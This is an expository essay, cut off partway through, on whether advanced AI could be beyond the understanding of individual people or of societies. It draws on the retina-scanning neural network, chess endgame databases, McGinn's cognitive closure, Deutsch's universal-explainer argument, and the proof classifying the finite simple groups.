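# Could advanced AI be beyond human understanding, for individuals, for societies, or for both?

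## What it means for an AI to be beyond a person or a society

People can confirm the results of some AI systems without being able to say how the systems reach them. One example is a neural network, a program with millions of internal numbers that training adjusts until its outputs fit a set of examples. From a single photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, this network can tell whether the eye is a man's or a woman's. *Association between fundus sex index and hypertension, diabetes mellitus, and smoking* (Yamashita, Asaoka and colleagues, 2026) reports that it scores 0.97 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfection 1. This means that, given one man's photograph and one woman's chosen at random, the network ranks the pair correctly about 97 times in 100. The paper also reports that it remains unclear which features of the eye the network relies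 on, although researchers have tried heat maps that mark the most influential regions of the photograph.

In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues tested 26 ophthalmologists on the same task. The doctors did no better than chance, and no better than 31 non-experts.

There is a partial explanation. Yamashita's group measured 42 features of each eye and fitted an ordinary statistical model to them, which correctly identified the sex of 80.4% of people over 40. Women's optic discs (the spot where the optic nerve leaves the eye) tend to be more oval, their blood vessels run closer to the centre of vision, and the colour around the disc is greener. It is hard to say how much the network picks up beyond this, because its score of 0.97 is not a share of correct answers, as the 80.4% is, and the eyes came from different populations.

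The retina is a narrow and harmless case, and people have made some progress on it. The larger question is whether some behaviour of advanced AI could stay beyond human understanding, however long people worked at it. The answer may differ between one person and a society that pools its members' knowledge and uses computers, the internet and other AI systems. A cognitive horizon is the limit of what a given person or group can come to understand with the means it has. The term has no settled technical definition, so a claim about "the" human horizon means little unless it specifies whose horizon and what kind of understanding. Chen, Grimm and colleagues, in *Machine understanding*, recommend similar precision about whether machines understand things. They want every such claim put in the form "Does S understand T?", with S and T specified.

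### Four things people may be unable to do

"Nobody understands what it is doing" can mean that nobody can predict the system's behaviour beforehand, explain it afterwards, check that it is right or safe, or learn to do the same thing. These are separate failures, as the retina network shows. Its answers are easy to check, since the patients' records give their sex. Anyone who has seen the records can predict the answers almost as easily, without knowing anything about the network. People have only partly explained its behaviour. Delavari and colleagues went on to teach their ophthalmologists some retinal features that they had drawn from a network, and the doctors improved by 2.63 standard deviations, a very large effect by the usual conventions.

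Chess is a sharper example, in which people fail completely at prediction but succeed at checking. Chess programs can consult endgame databases, which list every possible position with a handful of pieces left on the board. The computer scientist Ken Thompson built an early one in the 1980s by working backwards from all the checkmates and recording each position's distance to mate. Friedel (2015), in *Just one of 17,823,400,766 positions*, describes a result of extending the method to six pieces. With king, rook and knight against king and two knights, there are 17,823,400,766 positions with White to move, and in one of them (leaving aside its mirror images) White can force mate but needs 262 moves to do it. The first is a king move that makes no threat and has no contact with any enemy piece, yet any other first move gives up the win. At eleven of White's first fourteen turns, only one move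 keeps the win.

Friedel once took two positions from this ending to a training camp where Garry Kasparov, then the strongest player alive, was working with four of the best analysts. One position arose from the other after twelve moves, each the only winning move. Friedel asked only which position came first. Kasparov burst out laughing, because there was no way to tell.

Yet people know that the moves are right, and the reason is easy to state. Write D(p) for the number of moves White needs to force mate from position p when both sides play as well as possible. If White can mate at once, D(p) = 1. Otherwise

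D(p) = 1 + min over White's moves of (max over Black's replies of D(p′)),

where p′ is the position after the move and the reply. White picks the move that shortens the game most, and Black the reply that drags it out longest. A patient amateur can check any single entry in the database against the entries it depends on, and a second program, written by someone else, can check all of them. The amateur who does this has no more idea than before of what the king step is *for*.

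The example is limited in two ways. First, its moves come from a finished table, and no such table exists for the middle of a game. A player who doubts an engine's move there can only play on or ask another engine, which gives evidence but not proof. Second, chess has an exact goal, checkmate. Many of the things people would like an AI to do involve goals such as "safe" that mostly lack a definition, so somebody has to decide what counts as a right answer before anyone can check one.

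Friedel thinks it quite likely that nobody will ever understand the point of the moves, though he allows that a few decades of intense work might be enough. In the meantime, he says, players who practise against the database become considerably better at such endings, though never perfect.

### Cognitive closure

In 1989, Colin McGinn's *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* introduced "cognitive closure", the philosophers' term for the strictest kind of limit on understanding. McGinn defines a type of mind M as closed to a property P, or to a theory T, exactly when M's "concept-forming procedures" "cannot extend to a grasp of P", or to an understanding of T. Closure is therefore relative to a kind of mind. A monkey may be able to conceive things that a rat cannot, and people have conceived the property of being an electron, which is presumably closed to monkeys. Being closed to some minds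 does not make a property less real or in any way miraculous.

A mind that cannot grasp an explanation may still notice that something needs explaining. McGinn imagines a creature that can form only ideas copied from its perceptions. It could never conceive of atoms, but it would see the things that atoms explain and, if moderately bright, would be permanently puzzled by them. He thinks humans are in this position about consciousness. In his view, some natural property of the brain explains it, but the way humans form concepts prevents them from conceiving of that property.

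By this standard, people's failure so far to explain a machine's output is far from closure. The retina network would qualify only if no human could ever form concepts of the features it relies on, and the ophthalmologists' improvement is evidence that people can form concepts of at least some of them.

Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, object that talk of closure conflates several questions, and draw three distinctions to separate them. One is between *representational access*, the ability to form an accurate theory or description of something, and *imaginative understanding*, an intuitive grasp of that theory. Their example is the tesseract, the four-dimensional counterpart of a cube. Mathematicians can work out that it has 16 corners, 32 edges and 24 square faces, and can describe its symmetries and the shadows it would cast in three dimensions. But it is doubtful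 that any of them can picture it the way everybody can picture a cube.

McGinn's definition treats grasping the property and understanding the theory as equivalent. Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, argue that his case fails here because his evidence is that the problem baffles people, which bears on whether they could make sense of the answer, not on whether they could find it. The objection seems right, though limited. Quantum mechanics also baffles people, yet its predictions are extremely accurate.

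The developers of a neural network have every one of its internal numbers on file, so they have a perfectly accurate description of it from the first day. If this kind of representational access were enough, no AI could be beyond the people who hold its file. Chen and colleagues imagine two programs that give the distance an object falls in a given time. One looks the answer up in a list of past observations. The other computes it from the formula d = ½gt², where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and ignores air friction. On a made-up test, the list gets 83% right and the formula 76%. Some people will say that the list shows the better understanding because it scores higher, and others that the formula does because it captures how distance depends on time. Chen and colleagues leave the choice open, but it matters a good deal for the question of human horizons, because a file of network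 weights is like the list, and so is the chess database. A person who owns either can have all the right answers and still be unable to say what would change if things were slightly different, which is a large part of what people want from an explanation.

Boudry and colleagues also separate bare minds from aided ones. Nobody can see ultraviolet light with the naked eye, but scientists study it with instruments. Writing, mathematics and computers extend thought in a similar way. No scientist could model the planet's climate in her head, but she can do it with a computer. Other people are also an aid, perhaps the most important one. The two extremes are an *unaided individual*, who thinks without instruments, computers or anyone's help, and an *aided society*, in which many people share what they know through institutions and the internet and use computers, including AI. Most real cases lie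 somewhere between. The amateur with a chess database at home is one person with a lot of help, and a statement about what "a person" can understand may be true of her only when she has her laptop.

The remaining distinction is between hard and soft limits. A *hard limit* is a point past which no progress is possible. At a *soft limit*, progress continues, but each gain is smaller than the last and takes more effort. Boudry and colleagues compare a hard limit to a wall and a soft limit to a swamp. They expect soft limits, and they also argue that aided minds have no known outer limit. Someone at a soft limit may find it difficult to tell that it is not a hard one. Friedel described the same lack of progress on the 262-move win in both ways. He said that nobody will ever understand it, which implies a hard limit, and that decades of work might be enough, which implies a soft one.

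### What it is for a society to understand something

A society has no head in which an idea can become clear, so it takes some work to say what its understanding could consist of. *Collective understanding* is, roughly, a group's capacity to explain and reason about something by combining its members' partial understanding. Zhu, Lu and Ding (2026), in *Understanding-First AI Engineering*, give the idea a working definition, meant for people who design AI systems, that avoids any appeal to a collective mind. A group has collective understanding of a subject when

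- its members have complementary understanding of it,
- they can locate the relevant expertise and combine it,
- they can examine their disagreements, and
- they can maintain or renew all this as the evidence changes or as people come and go.

The definition does not require consensus, or that any one person understand everything. A materials scientist and a community representative can each know what they need to know about a new technology without being able to do the other's job. An answer stored in a repository does not count as understanding. It is only a resource until people have usable ways of connecting it with what they can do. By this test, the chess community has the 262-move solution but does not yet understand it. Zhu and colleagues propose the definition but have not tested it on real organisations, so it is better suited to sorting cases than to measuring them.

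With the individual and the society both defined, there are four possible cases.

| Who can understand it | Example |
|---|---|
| One person and a society | The formula for a falling object, which a pupil can learn in an afternoon |
| A society only | The discovery of the Higgs boson, a subatomic particle: Boudry and colleagues think it probable that no single scientist understands all the details |
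| Neither | The property of the brain that accounts for consciousness, if McGinn is right |
| One person only | The expert in quantum physics who senses that a result is wrong and cannot tell anyone how she knows |

The last row is possible even though the expert is herself a member of society. Her colleagues can find her and ask for her verdict, but if a second expert disagrees, they cannot examine the disagreement, and when she retires, they cannot replace what she knew. She meets only the first half of the definition given by Zhu and colleagues. Boudry and colleagues, who give the example, say only that such experts cannot *always* put the error into words, so the case is a matter of degree.

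The row for "neither" has no example that everybody accepts, and perhaps it can't have one. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, quoted by Boudry and colleagues, points out that framing a question as unanswerable already sets people to work on it. For AI, the candidates are mostly hypothetical. One is *strong uncontainability*, the idea that an agent might have strategies that observers would not expect to work, even if told exactly what they were, unless they also learned more background facts.

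People who write about the limits of understanding disagree about whether advanced AI will be beyond individuals, societies, both or neither. Some think a single person can in principle understand anything. Others think societies can understand things that individuals cannot. A more pessimistic view is that some AI behaviour is beyond both. Another is that people usually run out of time and attention before they reach the limits of their ability.

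## The view that one person can in principle understand anything

The best-known defender of this view is probably David Deutsch, an Oxford physicist and a founder of quantum computing. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that the world can be explained and that people are "universal explainers", able to explain anything that can be explained. He thinks an AI that could explain things would also be a universal explainer, and therefore a person, able in principle to explain the same things as anyone else.

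Deutsch answers the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who speculated that some aspects of reality are beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion, reproduces the passage and disputes it. Deutsch replies that if human brains lack only speed or memory, computers can supply more, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If they lack something else, Rees is saying that part of the world has no explanation, which Deutsch regards as an appeal to the supernatural.

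Together with what he has said in later interviews, the argument runs as follows:

1. A human brain is a universal computer. Apart from limits of speed and memory, it can run any program that any other physical object can run.
2. People can add speed and memory to themselves, using the same technology that an AI runs on.
3. The ability to explain belongs to a program, and it arrives in one jump. Humans have made the jump, and there is no higher level to reach.
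4. To suppose that something is explicable to another mind, but never to people, is to suppose that the world is not explicable.

It follows that people can understand whatever an AI can understand.

The conclusion covers only what has a good explanation. According to *Book Review*, an online summary of the book, Deutsch considers an explanation good if it accounts for the observations and is hard to vary. Some of what an AI does may have no such explanation. If nothing shorter than a full list of a network's numbers accounts for its behaviour, there is no explanation for even a cleverer mind to find.

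Deutsch thinks people can in principle understand anything, but not that they can predict everything. When Patel, in *David Deutsch*, asked what could show that some problems are insoluble, Deutsch imagined laws of physics that contain a function nobody can evaluate. Physicists would write it as f(x) and be unable to make some predictions, but they could still understand the function's properties. Deutsch also doesn't claim that people will always succeed. He told Naval (2023), in *David Deutsch*, that they have the necessary ability but may miss a solution that is close at hand.

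### Carrying out every step

A Turing machine is an idealised computer that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape according to a fixed list of rules. A universal Turing machine can imitate any other if its tape contains a description of that machine. In Sana's *David Deutsch*, a podcast interview, Deutsch argues that people have at least this power, because they can simulate such a machine by mental arithmetic, and that they cannot have more, because no model of computation is more powerful.

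One objection in the online discussion is that a truly universal machine has infinite memory, and people don't. Deutsch answered much the same point when Walker asked him about computational universality in *David Deutsch & Steven Pinker (First Ever Public Dialogue)*. He said that an ordinary computer also has finite memory and will one day break down, but it behaves exactly as the ideal machine would on any task that fits within those limits. That seems fair, but the more serious difficulty is that a person can follow a program perfectly without understanding what it does.

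Suppose a language model has 100 billion adjustable numbers and uses each in one multiplication and one addition to produce a word, for a total of 200 billion steps. A person working by hand at one step a second, eight hours every day, would complete about 630 million steps in sixty years, so producing a single word would take more than 300 lifetimes of this work.

If she has all the time and paper she wants, she can finish, and the result is a word of Mandarin, which she cannot read. She has carried out every step and can recheck any of them or start again with different numbers, but she doesn't know what the question was, what the answer means, or whether a slightly different question would have changed it.

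This is a version of the philosopher John Searle's "Chinese room", in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Some philosophers reply that the man and the rulebook together understand Chinese. One contributor to the online discussion is willing to grant that the combined system understands, but points out that the man still does not. The same answer applies here, because the question is whether she understands, not whether a combined system does.

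It is also possible to understand a calculation that nobody can carry out. The same discussion mentions the Ackermann function, which has three rules:

A(0, n) = n + 1
A(m + 1, 0) = A(m, 1)
A(m + 1, n + 1) = A(m, A(m + 1, n))

A patient teenager can work out the first few rows of the Ackermann function, A(m, n). When m is 1 the function adds 2 to n, when m is 2 it roughly doubles n, and when m is 3 it grows like the powers of 2. When m is 4 it grows like towers of powers, and A(4, 2) already has 19,729 digits. Nobody will ever write out A(5, 5), but it is easy to see why it is so large, because each row repeats the operation of the row before.

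Deutsch would probably accept all this. He told Sana's hosts that he is doing something "mindless" when he adds 357 to 753. In his reply to Rees, he distinguishes an inability that "mere automation" could not cure from a lack of speed or memory, a distinction that would be pointless if computing and explaining were the same thing. So although it is well established that people can follow any program, that ability does not give them the power to explain everything. Whether they have that power depends on the claim about the jump.

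### Whether explaining comes in one jump

Deutsch models the jump on the history of computers. He told Walker that half a century ago, a washing machine had custom-built circuits that could only run a washing machine. Universal chips then became so cheap that it was easier to program one for the job. If a computer can run any program, other computers can surpass it only in speed and memory, and Deutsch thinks explanation works in a similar way.

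He has a good explanation of why animals fall short. Only humans and their close relatives have ever made a campfire, though many other species would have benefited from one. Evolution works by small changes, and the creature must be able to survive after each one. As he told Naval, there is no such thing as a partially functional campfire. The bombardier beetle could evolve its jet of boiling water because squirting cold water at an enemy is already somewhat useful, and warm water is more so. A person can think through any number of useless half-finished fires on the way to one that works.

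Patel raised the case of a cat that climbs onto a countertop and jumps at a door handle, having never seen it done. Deutsch answered that a cat's genes contain very sophisticated programs for dealing with unfamiliar surroundings, and that these also work on doors. He said that wolves don't tell stories, even though telling a story about a wolf takes far less programming than being a wolf.

This is decent evidence that humans can do something other animals cannot, but much weaker evidence that nothing is beyond humans. There is a proof that one computing machine can imitate all the others. Nobody has proved anything similar about explanation, and Deutsch himself says that general intelligence is the one kind of program that people don't understand "even in principle". It is hard to see how anyone could know that no other program is better without knowing how this one works.

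He is more careful about this in the book than in the interviews. In the book, his "guess" is that every AI would be a general-purpose explainer (by AI he meant what he now calls AGI, artificial general intelligence). He allows that other levels are conceivable and assumes only "tentatively" that there are none, because he knows of no plausible argument for them. By 2023 he was telling Naval that the human way of creating knowledge is the ultimate one.

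Differences between people are also a problem for the theory. Patel pointed out that 21 to 24% of Americans fell into the lowest level of a national literacy survey, meaning they could not find the expiry date on a driving licence or total a bank deposit slip. Deutsch said that even they could, in principle, explain quantum computing. He argued that so many people cannot all have damaged brains, so the obstacle must be what he calls software, meaning their ideas and habits, which people can change. An acquaintance of his would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to learn it, while some of Deutsch's own relatives, forced to migrate, quickly learned languages they had never expected to speak.

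Patel then brought up identical twins raised in different families, whose IQ scores correlate at about 0.8. Deutsch suggested that the twins might share some unidentified trait that leads both sets of parents to treat them alike. That is possible, but he gave no evidence for it.

This defense means that a person's failure to understand something never refutes the theory, since Deutsch can say that the person wasn't ready or didn't want it enough. He accepts that experiments cannot refute it, because it is a philosophical theory. But then we can learn very little from it about what a given person, with her ideas and motives, will ever understand.

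One of his remarks to Patel is a bigger problem for this view than the literacy figures. He said that an ape could be programmed with a fully human intellect, though this would take intricate changes to its neurons. If being able to understand something in principle includes being able to after such changes, then apes can in principle understand quantum theory, and people are not special. If it doesn't, then the program that people have now must already be universal, which has not been proved.

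### Innate limits

Boudry and colleagues collect the main arguments for the opposing view, which starts from biology. The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguishes problems, which people can hope to solve, from mysteries, which they can't. He thinks science depends on a "science forming faculty", a set of mental capacities, and he calls it a "truism" that this faculty has limits like any other part of human biology.

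The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that it would be odd if evolution had equipped human ancestors to understand the universe at large, since they had no need to. Natural selection produces quick solutions to the problems an organism actually faces, and it does not favor brainpower that makes no difference to survival.

The philosopher Jerry Fodor argues more generally that any finite thinking system has a built-in structure that restricts the kinds of thoughts it can have, so there are bound to be "thoughts that we are unequipped to think". He dismisses the idea of a mind with no such bounds as incoherent.

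Fodor's argument applies to AI systems as much as to brains. Each would have its own unthinkable thoughts, and it doesn't follow that an AI's limits would be wider than a person's in every area, or even in most. One objection to Pinker's argument is that evolution gave people no reason to play the piano either, yet people can play it. Pinker is also not a complete pessimist. He told Walker that he took the epigraph of one of his books from Deutsch, who says roughly that all problems are solvable given the right knowledge, unless a solution would violate the laws of nature.

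Dogs and pigs will never understand prime numbers, the rules of chess or the properties of electrons, and some infer that humans probably have similar blind spots. Boudry and colleagues reply that the difference between humans and other animals may resemble the one between an adding machine and a universal computer. The computer descends from the adding machine, but the adding machine can perform only a few operations, while the computer is limited only by time and memory. Language and mathematics may have removed similar limits on human thought, because people can always add to them, whereas a dog has no notation for writing down a new idea and building another on it.

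Boudry and colleagues also imagine extraterrestrial anthropologists visiting Earth 40,000 years ago. The visitors note that humans evolved among slow, medium-sized objects in weak gravity, and conclude that humans will never understand curved space-time or quantum physics unless their biology changes. Humans have since come to understand both, though their biology has hardly changed.

The story is a good reason not to declare that people will never understand some particular thing. It is a weak argument that there are no limits at all, because a list of everything people have come to understand cannot include anything they can't. The progress it describes also depended largely on generations of people working together, so it supports the claim about humanity as a whole more than the claim about any one person.

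Deutsch replied to Rees that such limits amount to the supernatural. But, as McGinn's example of the electron shows, a thing can be closed to some minds without being miraculous. Deutsch does have a point when someone uses a limit to settle a particular question. He told Patel that anyone who calls something impossible owes an explanation of why it is. Mathematicians have met this standard by proving that some propositions are undecidable, but a worry about human hubris doesn't explain why anything is impossible. It therefore isn't enough to declare consciousness or a neural network beyond human reach. Rees, however, said only that such things *could* exist, and his lack of proof doesn't show that Deutsch is right.

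### Memory, speed and the augmented person

Even if people lack no special faculty, they may not have enough of the ordinary ones. A contributor to the online discussion argues that limits on memory restrict the theories a person can entertain, so that a difference of degree becomes a difference of kind. Another replies that people can create whatever memory they need. They can, but most of it is on paper or on a disk, and a person has to read what is stored there before it can help her see how two ideas fit together.

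People usually get around this by treating a complicated idea as a single unit. A mathematician, for example, gives an object a name and a symbol, learns a few facts about it, and can then combine it with others she has treated in the same way. This works extremely well when a subject divides into parts that she can study more or less separately. But if every part of an explanation depends on all the others, there may be no good way to divide it, and writing more down will not help. Nobody has shown whether every true explanation can be divided conveniently, and much of the disagreement stems from this.

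Lifespan is a simpler limit. With current lifespans, no one person can learn something that takes 300 years to learn, even if she could in principle understand it. Deutsch concedes that such limits exist. He told Patel that some problems would take longer than the age of the universe to compute, and he excludes limits like these when he says that people can run any program.

He answers all of this with augmentation. If somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, people can use that computer, or the same technology, to think just as fast. He told Sana's hosts that a fast AI is just one with a fast computer, and "a human can have a fast computer". He makes the same argument about specialised hardware. If some part of the brain were necessary for love or mathematical insight, and a person were born without it, a device could replace it by computing the right signals, because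 that part receives and sends signals like any other.

Patel doubted that people could expand human memory and speed so easily. Even if they could, it is unclear whether the augmented person would still be the individual the question was about.

A person who reasons with a pencil plainly still understands the result herself. Einstein is supposed to have said that he and his pencil were cleverer than he was. One contributor to the discussion says that Einstein used the pencil to store results and catch errors, but took the important points back into his head and went on reasoning with them. If a person uses a fast computer, her understanding depends on how much she takes back into her head in this way. Deutsch says that language models let him write perhaps twice as fast, and no one would doubt that he understands what he has written. But if the computer does the reasoning and she reads only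 the answer, she is in much the same position as someone who copies out Mandarin without understanding it.

The hard case is a device that becomes part of her mind. The same contributor agrees that, if the additions came slowly enough to feel like his own thoughts, his future self could come to understand anything. But that future self could not come back and explain it to him as he is now, any more than he could explain to his kindergarten self what group theory (the mathematics of symmetry) implies for semiconductors. The child could learn each symbol manipulation, but he would have no idea why he was doing it and couldn't work it out again if he forgot it.

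Deutsch could fairly answer that the child and the adult are the same person, and that nobody calls group theory beyond a child who will one day learn it. But children become adults without augmentation. If "a person" includes someone with as much added machinery as the AI has, his claim is close to the claim that something as capable as an AI can understand what an AI understands. That may well be true, but it doesn't help people who have to deal with an AI before anyone can augment them.

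### Quantum mechanics

Quantum mechanics is accurate but baffling, which makes it a good test of what a person can understand without a different brain. Richard Feynman, one of the great physicists of the last century, thought he could safely say that nobody understands it.

The basic difficulty fits on one line. The theory does not assign a probability to each way that something can happen. It assigns an amplitude, which is a complex number (a number with a direction as well as a size), and the probability is the square of the amplitude's size. If a particle of light can reach a detector by two routes, with amplitudes a and b, the probability that it arrives is

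P = |a + b|² = |a|² + |b|² + 2|a||b| cos φ,

where φ is the angle between the two directions. Say each amplitude has size ½. With only one route open, the particle arrives a quarter of the time. With both open, it may arrive always or never, depending on φ. So opening a second route can stop the particle from arriving at all. Nothing people know from roads and doors works like this, although a student can learn the formula in an hour.

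Boudry and colleagues describe how beginners have to trust the mathematics and calculate carefully to get even trivial results, while experts often know what sort of answer to expect before they do the full calculation. Beginners develop this intuition largely by comparing new ideas with things they already know. Students first picture the atom as a small solar system, then learn where that picture fails and why they need a better one. The solar system was itself once a strange idea, and Newton made it easier to grasp by comparing a planet to a cannonball fired from a very high mountain. One comparison can therefore build on another, with no obvious limit to how many times this can be repeated.

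Some of what seems strange about quantum mechanics is also true of ordinary waves. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle says that nobody can measure a particle's position and momentum together beyond a certain precision. For any wave, if Δx is the spread of its position and Δk the spread of its wavenumber (which measures how tightly packed the crests are), then Δx·Δk is at least ½. A ripple too short to contain a full wave, for example, has no definite wavelength. The only quantum part is the rule that momentum is ħ times wavenumber, where ħ is a constant of nature. Multiplying by ħ gives Heisenberg's principle, Δx·Δp ≥ ħ/2, so a person who has watched ripples on a pond already has some feeling for it.

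None of this amounts to complete understanding. Boudry and colleagues concede that even physicists who teach quantum mechanics may never have more than a partial picture of it, and that physicists don't try to agree on what a quantum state is. Deutsch is more satisfied, because he holds that one explanation has survived criticism, the "many worlds" account, in which every possible outcome happens in some branch of reality. Still, the limit on what an individual can understand here does not appear to be absolute.

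It is less clear how far this carries over to AI. Physicists can choose between several mathematical versions of quantum mechanics that make identical predictions. According to Boudry and colleagues, the standard version is dominant partly because it has many connections with waves and vectors, which students already know. Developers who train a neural network to get the right answers do not usually choose its inner workings to suit human minds in this way. Digital Trends' *the father of quantum computing believes AGI will be a person* reports that Deutsch sees current AI systems as "obedient optimizers", which offer correlations but no explanations. If he is right about them, people still have to find the explanations. He has given reasons to think that people can look for them, but these reasons do not guarantee that the explanations will be as teachable as quantum mechanics.

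## The view that societies understand what no single person can

Boudry and colleagues imagine extraterrestrial anthropologists who decided, 40,000 years ago, that humans would never understand curved space-time. The anthropologists went wrong by examining one brain at a time. Boudry and colleagues say that humans came to understand curved space-time with instruments, with mathematics that they could always extend, and "above all" by pooling what they knew. On this view, Deutsch's universal explainer is the wrong thing to measure, even if she exists, because most of what humans understand, they understand collectively.

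### How minds extend one another

The argument starts by distinguishing a bare mind from one aided by instruments, writing, mathematics, computers and other people. Boudry et al. say that a scientist extends her mind "horizontally" when she draws on her colleagues and "vertically" when she draws on earlier generations.

People can also combine these aids. A telescope is more useful to someone who knows calculus, and both are more useful to a team whose members have studied different subjects. There is no known limit to how far people can combine aids, and nobody can predict all the new ones people will invent.

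Boudry and colleagues conclude that the burden of proof lies with anyone who says people will never understand something. That person must show that no combination of aids, including future ones, would bring people any closer to understanding it. They think this is particularly awkward for McGinn, who says people can never know the nature of consciousness. To be sure of that, he would have to know what consciousness is like, how the human mind works and why the mind can't grasp it.

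McGinn has a partial answer. He conjectures that people understand things by breaking them into parts and finding the laws by which the parts combine, and that conscious states don't arise from parts of the brain in this way. If so, he needs to know only this one fact about consciousness rather than its whole nature. Boudry and colleagues reply that the conjecture is speculative and has little to do with current cognitive science.

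The argument works well against the claim that we could never understand something, but it doesn't establish that we eventually will. Boudry and colleagues admit that inquiry might one day end abruptly, and that there may be theories that only a few people, and eventually nobody, can grasp. A society whose theories nobody could grasp would have representational access, but none of its members would have imaginative understanding.

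The philosopher Ronald Giere used the term "distributed cognition" for thinking that several people and their equipment do together. He drew on the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins, who studied how the crew of a US Navy ship finds its position near land. Sailors on either side of the ship take the bearings of landmarks and telephone them in. One man writes the bearings down and another draws them as lines on a chart, which the sailors taking the bearings never need to see. The lines cross at the ship's position.

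Daniel Dennett goes further and speaks of distributed *comprehension*. He considers the belief that only individuals understand things a prejudice left over from the ideal of "the genius who has it all figured out".

The ship example is weaker evidence than Dennett needs. Hutchins also found that on the open sea, where there is plenty of time, one sailor does the whole job alone. The crew divides the work near land because they need a new answer every few minutes. The group is only doing faster what one person could do anyway. To support the claim that societies understand what *no* individual can, Dennett needs an example that one person couldn't handle even with plenty of time.

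### Comparing AI with humanity and its tools

Several writers have applied this view to superintelligence, which usually means a system that far exceeds the best human performance in almost every intellectual field. A 2013 essay in The Conversation argued that AI should be compared with all of humanity, equipped with its languages, books and computers, because comparing it with the brainpower of an average individual is less fair. The author called this larger whole the "Global Brain" and thought it had "no obvious ceiling". By this standard, the moment when machines surpass people looks much further off.

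Some of the essay's supporting reasons are out of date. The author pointed to the clumsy robots at that year's RoboCup, a football tournament for machines, and expected engineers to keep building machines for tasks people do poorly rather than those they do well. But mathematicians now use AI systems to write proofs. The essay's point about what to compare with what doesn't depend on these reasons, though.

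The economist Brad DeLong (2026), in *Anthology Super-Intelligence*, starts from how feeble people are alone. He describes Melissa Miller, a wilderness survival expert who spent 21 days in the Ecuadorian Amazon for a television programme. She had a fishing line, and her partner, a former US Army Ranger, had a knife. Miller lost 17 pounds and her partner lost 32. DeLong concludes that humans cooperated first and became intelligent as a result, rather than starting as clever animals who learned to cooperate.

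Another economist, Glen Weyl of Microsoft Research, thinks superintelligence has existed for thousands of years. According to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, his examples are corporations, democracies, religions and cultures, which can do things that people can't do alone. After the Second World War, he said, Japanese factories gave workers carefully chosen information about the rest of the production process, which helped them find better ways to do their own part. Nobody can teach every worker everything about making a car, Weyl said, so managers have to bet on which information matters most.

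These examples mainly show what groups can *do*. Making cars doesn't by itself show that a car company understands them, just as the retina network's high score doesn't show that it understands eyes. Weyl's workers are better evidence of understanding, because they used what they had learned to improve the process. In an earlier lecture outline, *What Is Man That Thou Art Mindful of Him?*, DeLong wonders whether humanity's collective intelligence is also "superwise" or only "more powerfully superstupid".

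The comparison is also true by definition if "humanity with its tools" includes every AI system. Humanity can then do whatever AI can do, whether or not people understand it. An AI system extends a society's understanding only if people can learn from what it produces.

### The classification of finite simple groups

Mathematics has a harder example than the ship. A group is a set of operations in which each one has an opposite that undoes it, and doing any two in a row has the same effect as doing a single one from the set. The 24 rotations that leave a plain cube looking the same form a group. Some groups break down into smaller ones, roughly as whole numbers break down into primes. Mathematicians call a group simple if it can't be broken down this way.

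The classification theorem lists all the finite simple groups. It can be stated in one sentence: each group belongs to one of three infinite families or is one of 26 exceptions. The largest exception, the Monster, has about 8 × 10⁵³ elements.

In 2015, Scientific American put the proof at some 15,000 pages (some people say closer to 10,000), in more than 500 journal articles by more than 100 authors. It is so long partly because it has to show that the list is complete. A mathematician can add a group to the list by constructing it, but to show that there are no others, she has to suppose that an unknown simple group exists and work through every form it could take.

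In 1972 Daniel Gorenstein of Rutgers University set out a 16-step plan for the proof, when most mathematicians expected it to take until the next century. Solomon's *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups* describes the strategy as a box with four compartments: small odd, small even, large odd and large even. The names come from the family that contains most of the simple groups, whose members consist of square grids of numbers. "Small" and "large" refer to the size of the grid, and "odd" and "even" to how many numbers there are to choose from when filling it.

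An unknown group doesn't come with a grid, so the definitions have to work without one. John Thompson therefore introduced a whole number, e(G), which measures roughly how many independent operations of a certain kind can occur together in particular subgroups of a group G. Each operation must return to the start after an odd number of repetitions, and the order in which the operations are done must not matter. A group on the even side is small, or "quasithin", if e(G) is at most 2.

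Gorenstein announced that mathematicians had completed the classification in February 1981, but nobody had finished the quasithin case. Ronan recalls in *The Classification* that an 800-page manuscript on it was never published, which became awkward when people went back over the proof. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith closed the gap in 2004 with two volumes of about 1,300 pages. Koichiro Harada and Ronald Solomon later filled in another omitted case.

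The French mathematician Jean-Pierre Serre had not accepted the announcement. *Developments in Formal Proofs* (2014) quotes him saying in 2004 that he had been arguing for years with group theorists who claimed to have a theorem. The gap is evidence both for and against collective understanding. A community of experts announced a proof with a large piece missing and took more than two decades to fix it, but its members did find the gap and knew what would fill it.

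### When the experts grow old

By 2015, according to Scientific American, perhaps only four people alive understood the proof: Aschbacher, Smith, Solomon and Richard Lyons, who were between 66 and 71. "We could die, or we could retire, or we could forget," Smith said. Solomon lamented that most other people treated the theorem as a black box.

Gorenstein had seen the danger by the early 1980s, when he, Lyons and Solomon began to rewrite the whole proof in one place because some of the original articles cited others that never came out. Gorenstein died in 1992. The first volume appeared in 1994 and the sixth in 2005, but no more followed for over ten years. In 2018 Solomon hoped that all twelve volumes would be out by 2023, but that year the American Mathematical Society (2023) published the tenth. Inna Capdeboscq, one of the few younger contributors, works at the University of Warwick, which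 gives the expected length as about 5,000 pages. The original aim was 3,000 or 4,000.

A single person may be able to understand the proof. The mathematician Brian Davies wrote in 2005 that no individual could comprehend it as it then stood. But Scientific American named four people who perhaps did, though Solomon, one of the four, said he didn't know that anyone had read everything. Someone reading five pages every working day could finish its 15,000 pages in about twelve years. The obstacles are the years of training needed first, the missing articles, and the fact that few people want to spend a career on something others have already proved. These seem to make understanding the proof difficult rather than impossible. The case shows that a society can have an explanation that perhaps nobody in it has fully understood, but it doesn't show that nobody could understand it.

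It also shows how much of an explanation can stay off the page. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FormaTheoria*, used AI systems to rewrite several major parts of the proof in Lean, a language in which a small program can check every step. They began with three sources and found they needed twelve more. Along the way they came across

- a lemma that is true only if a certain number is odd, a condition its author had established elsewhere and left out of the statement,
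- the same wrong letter in a definition in two different books, and
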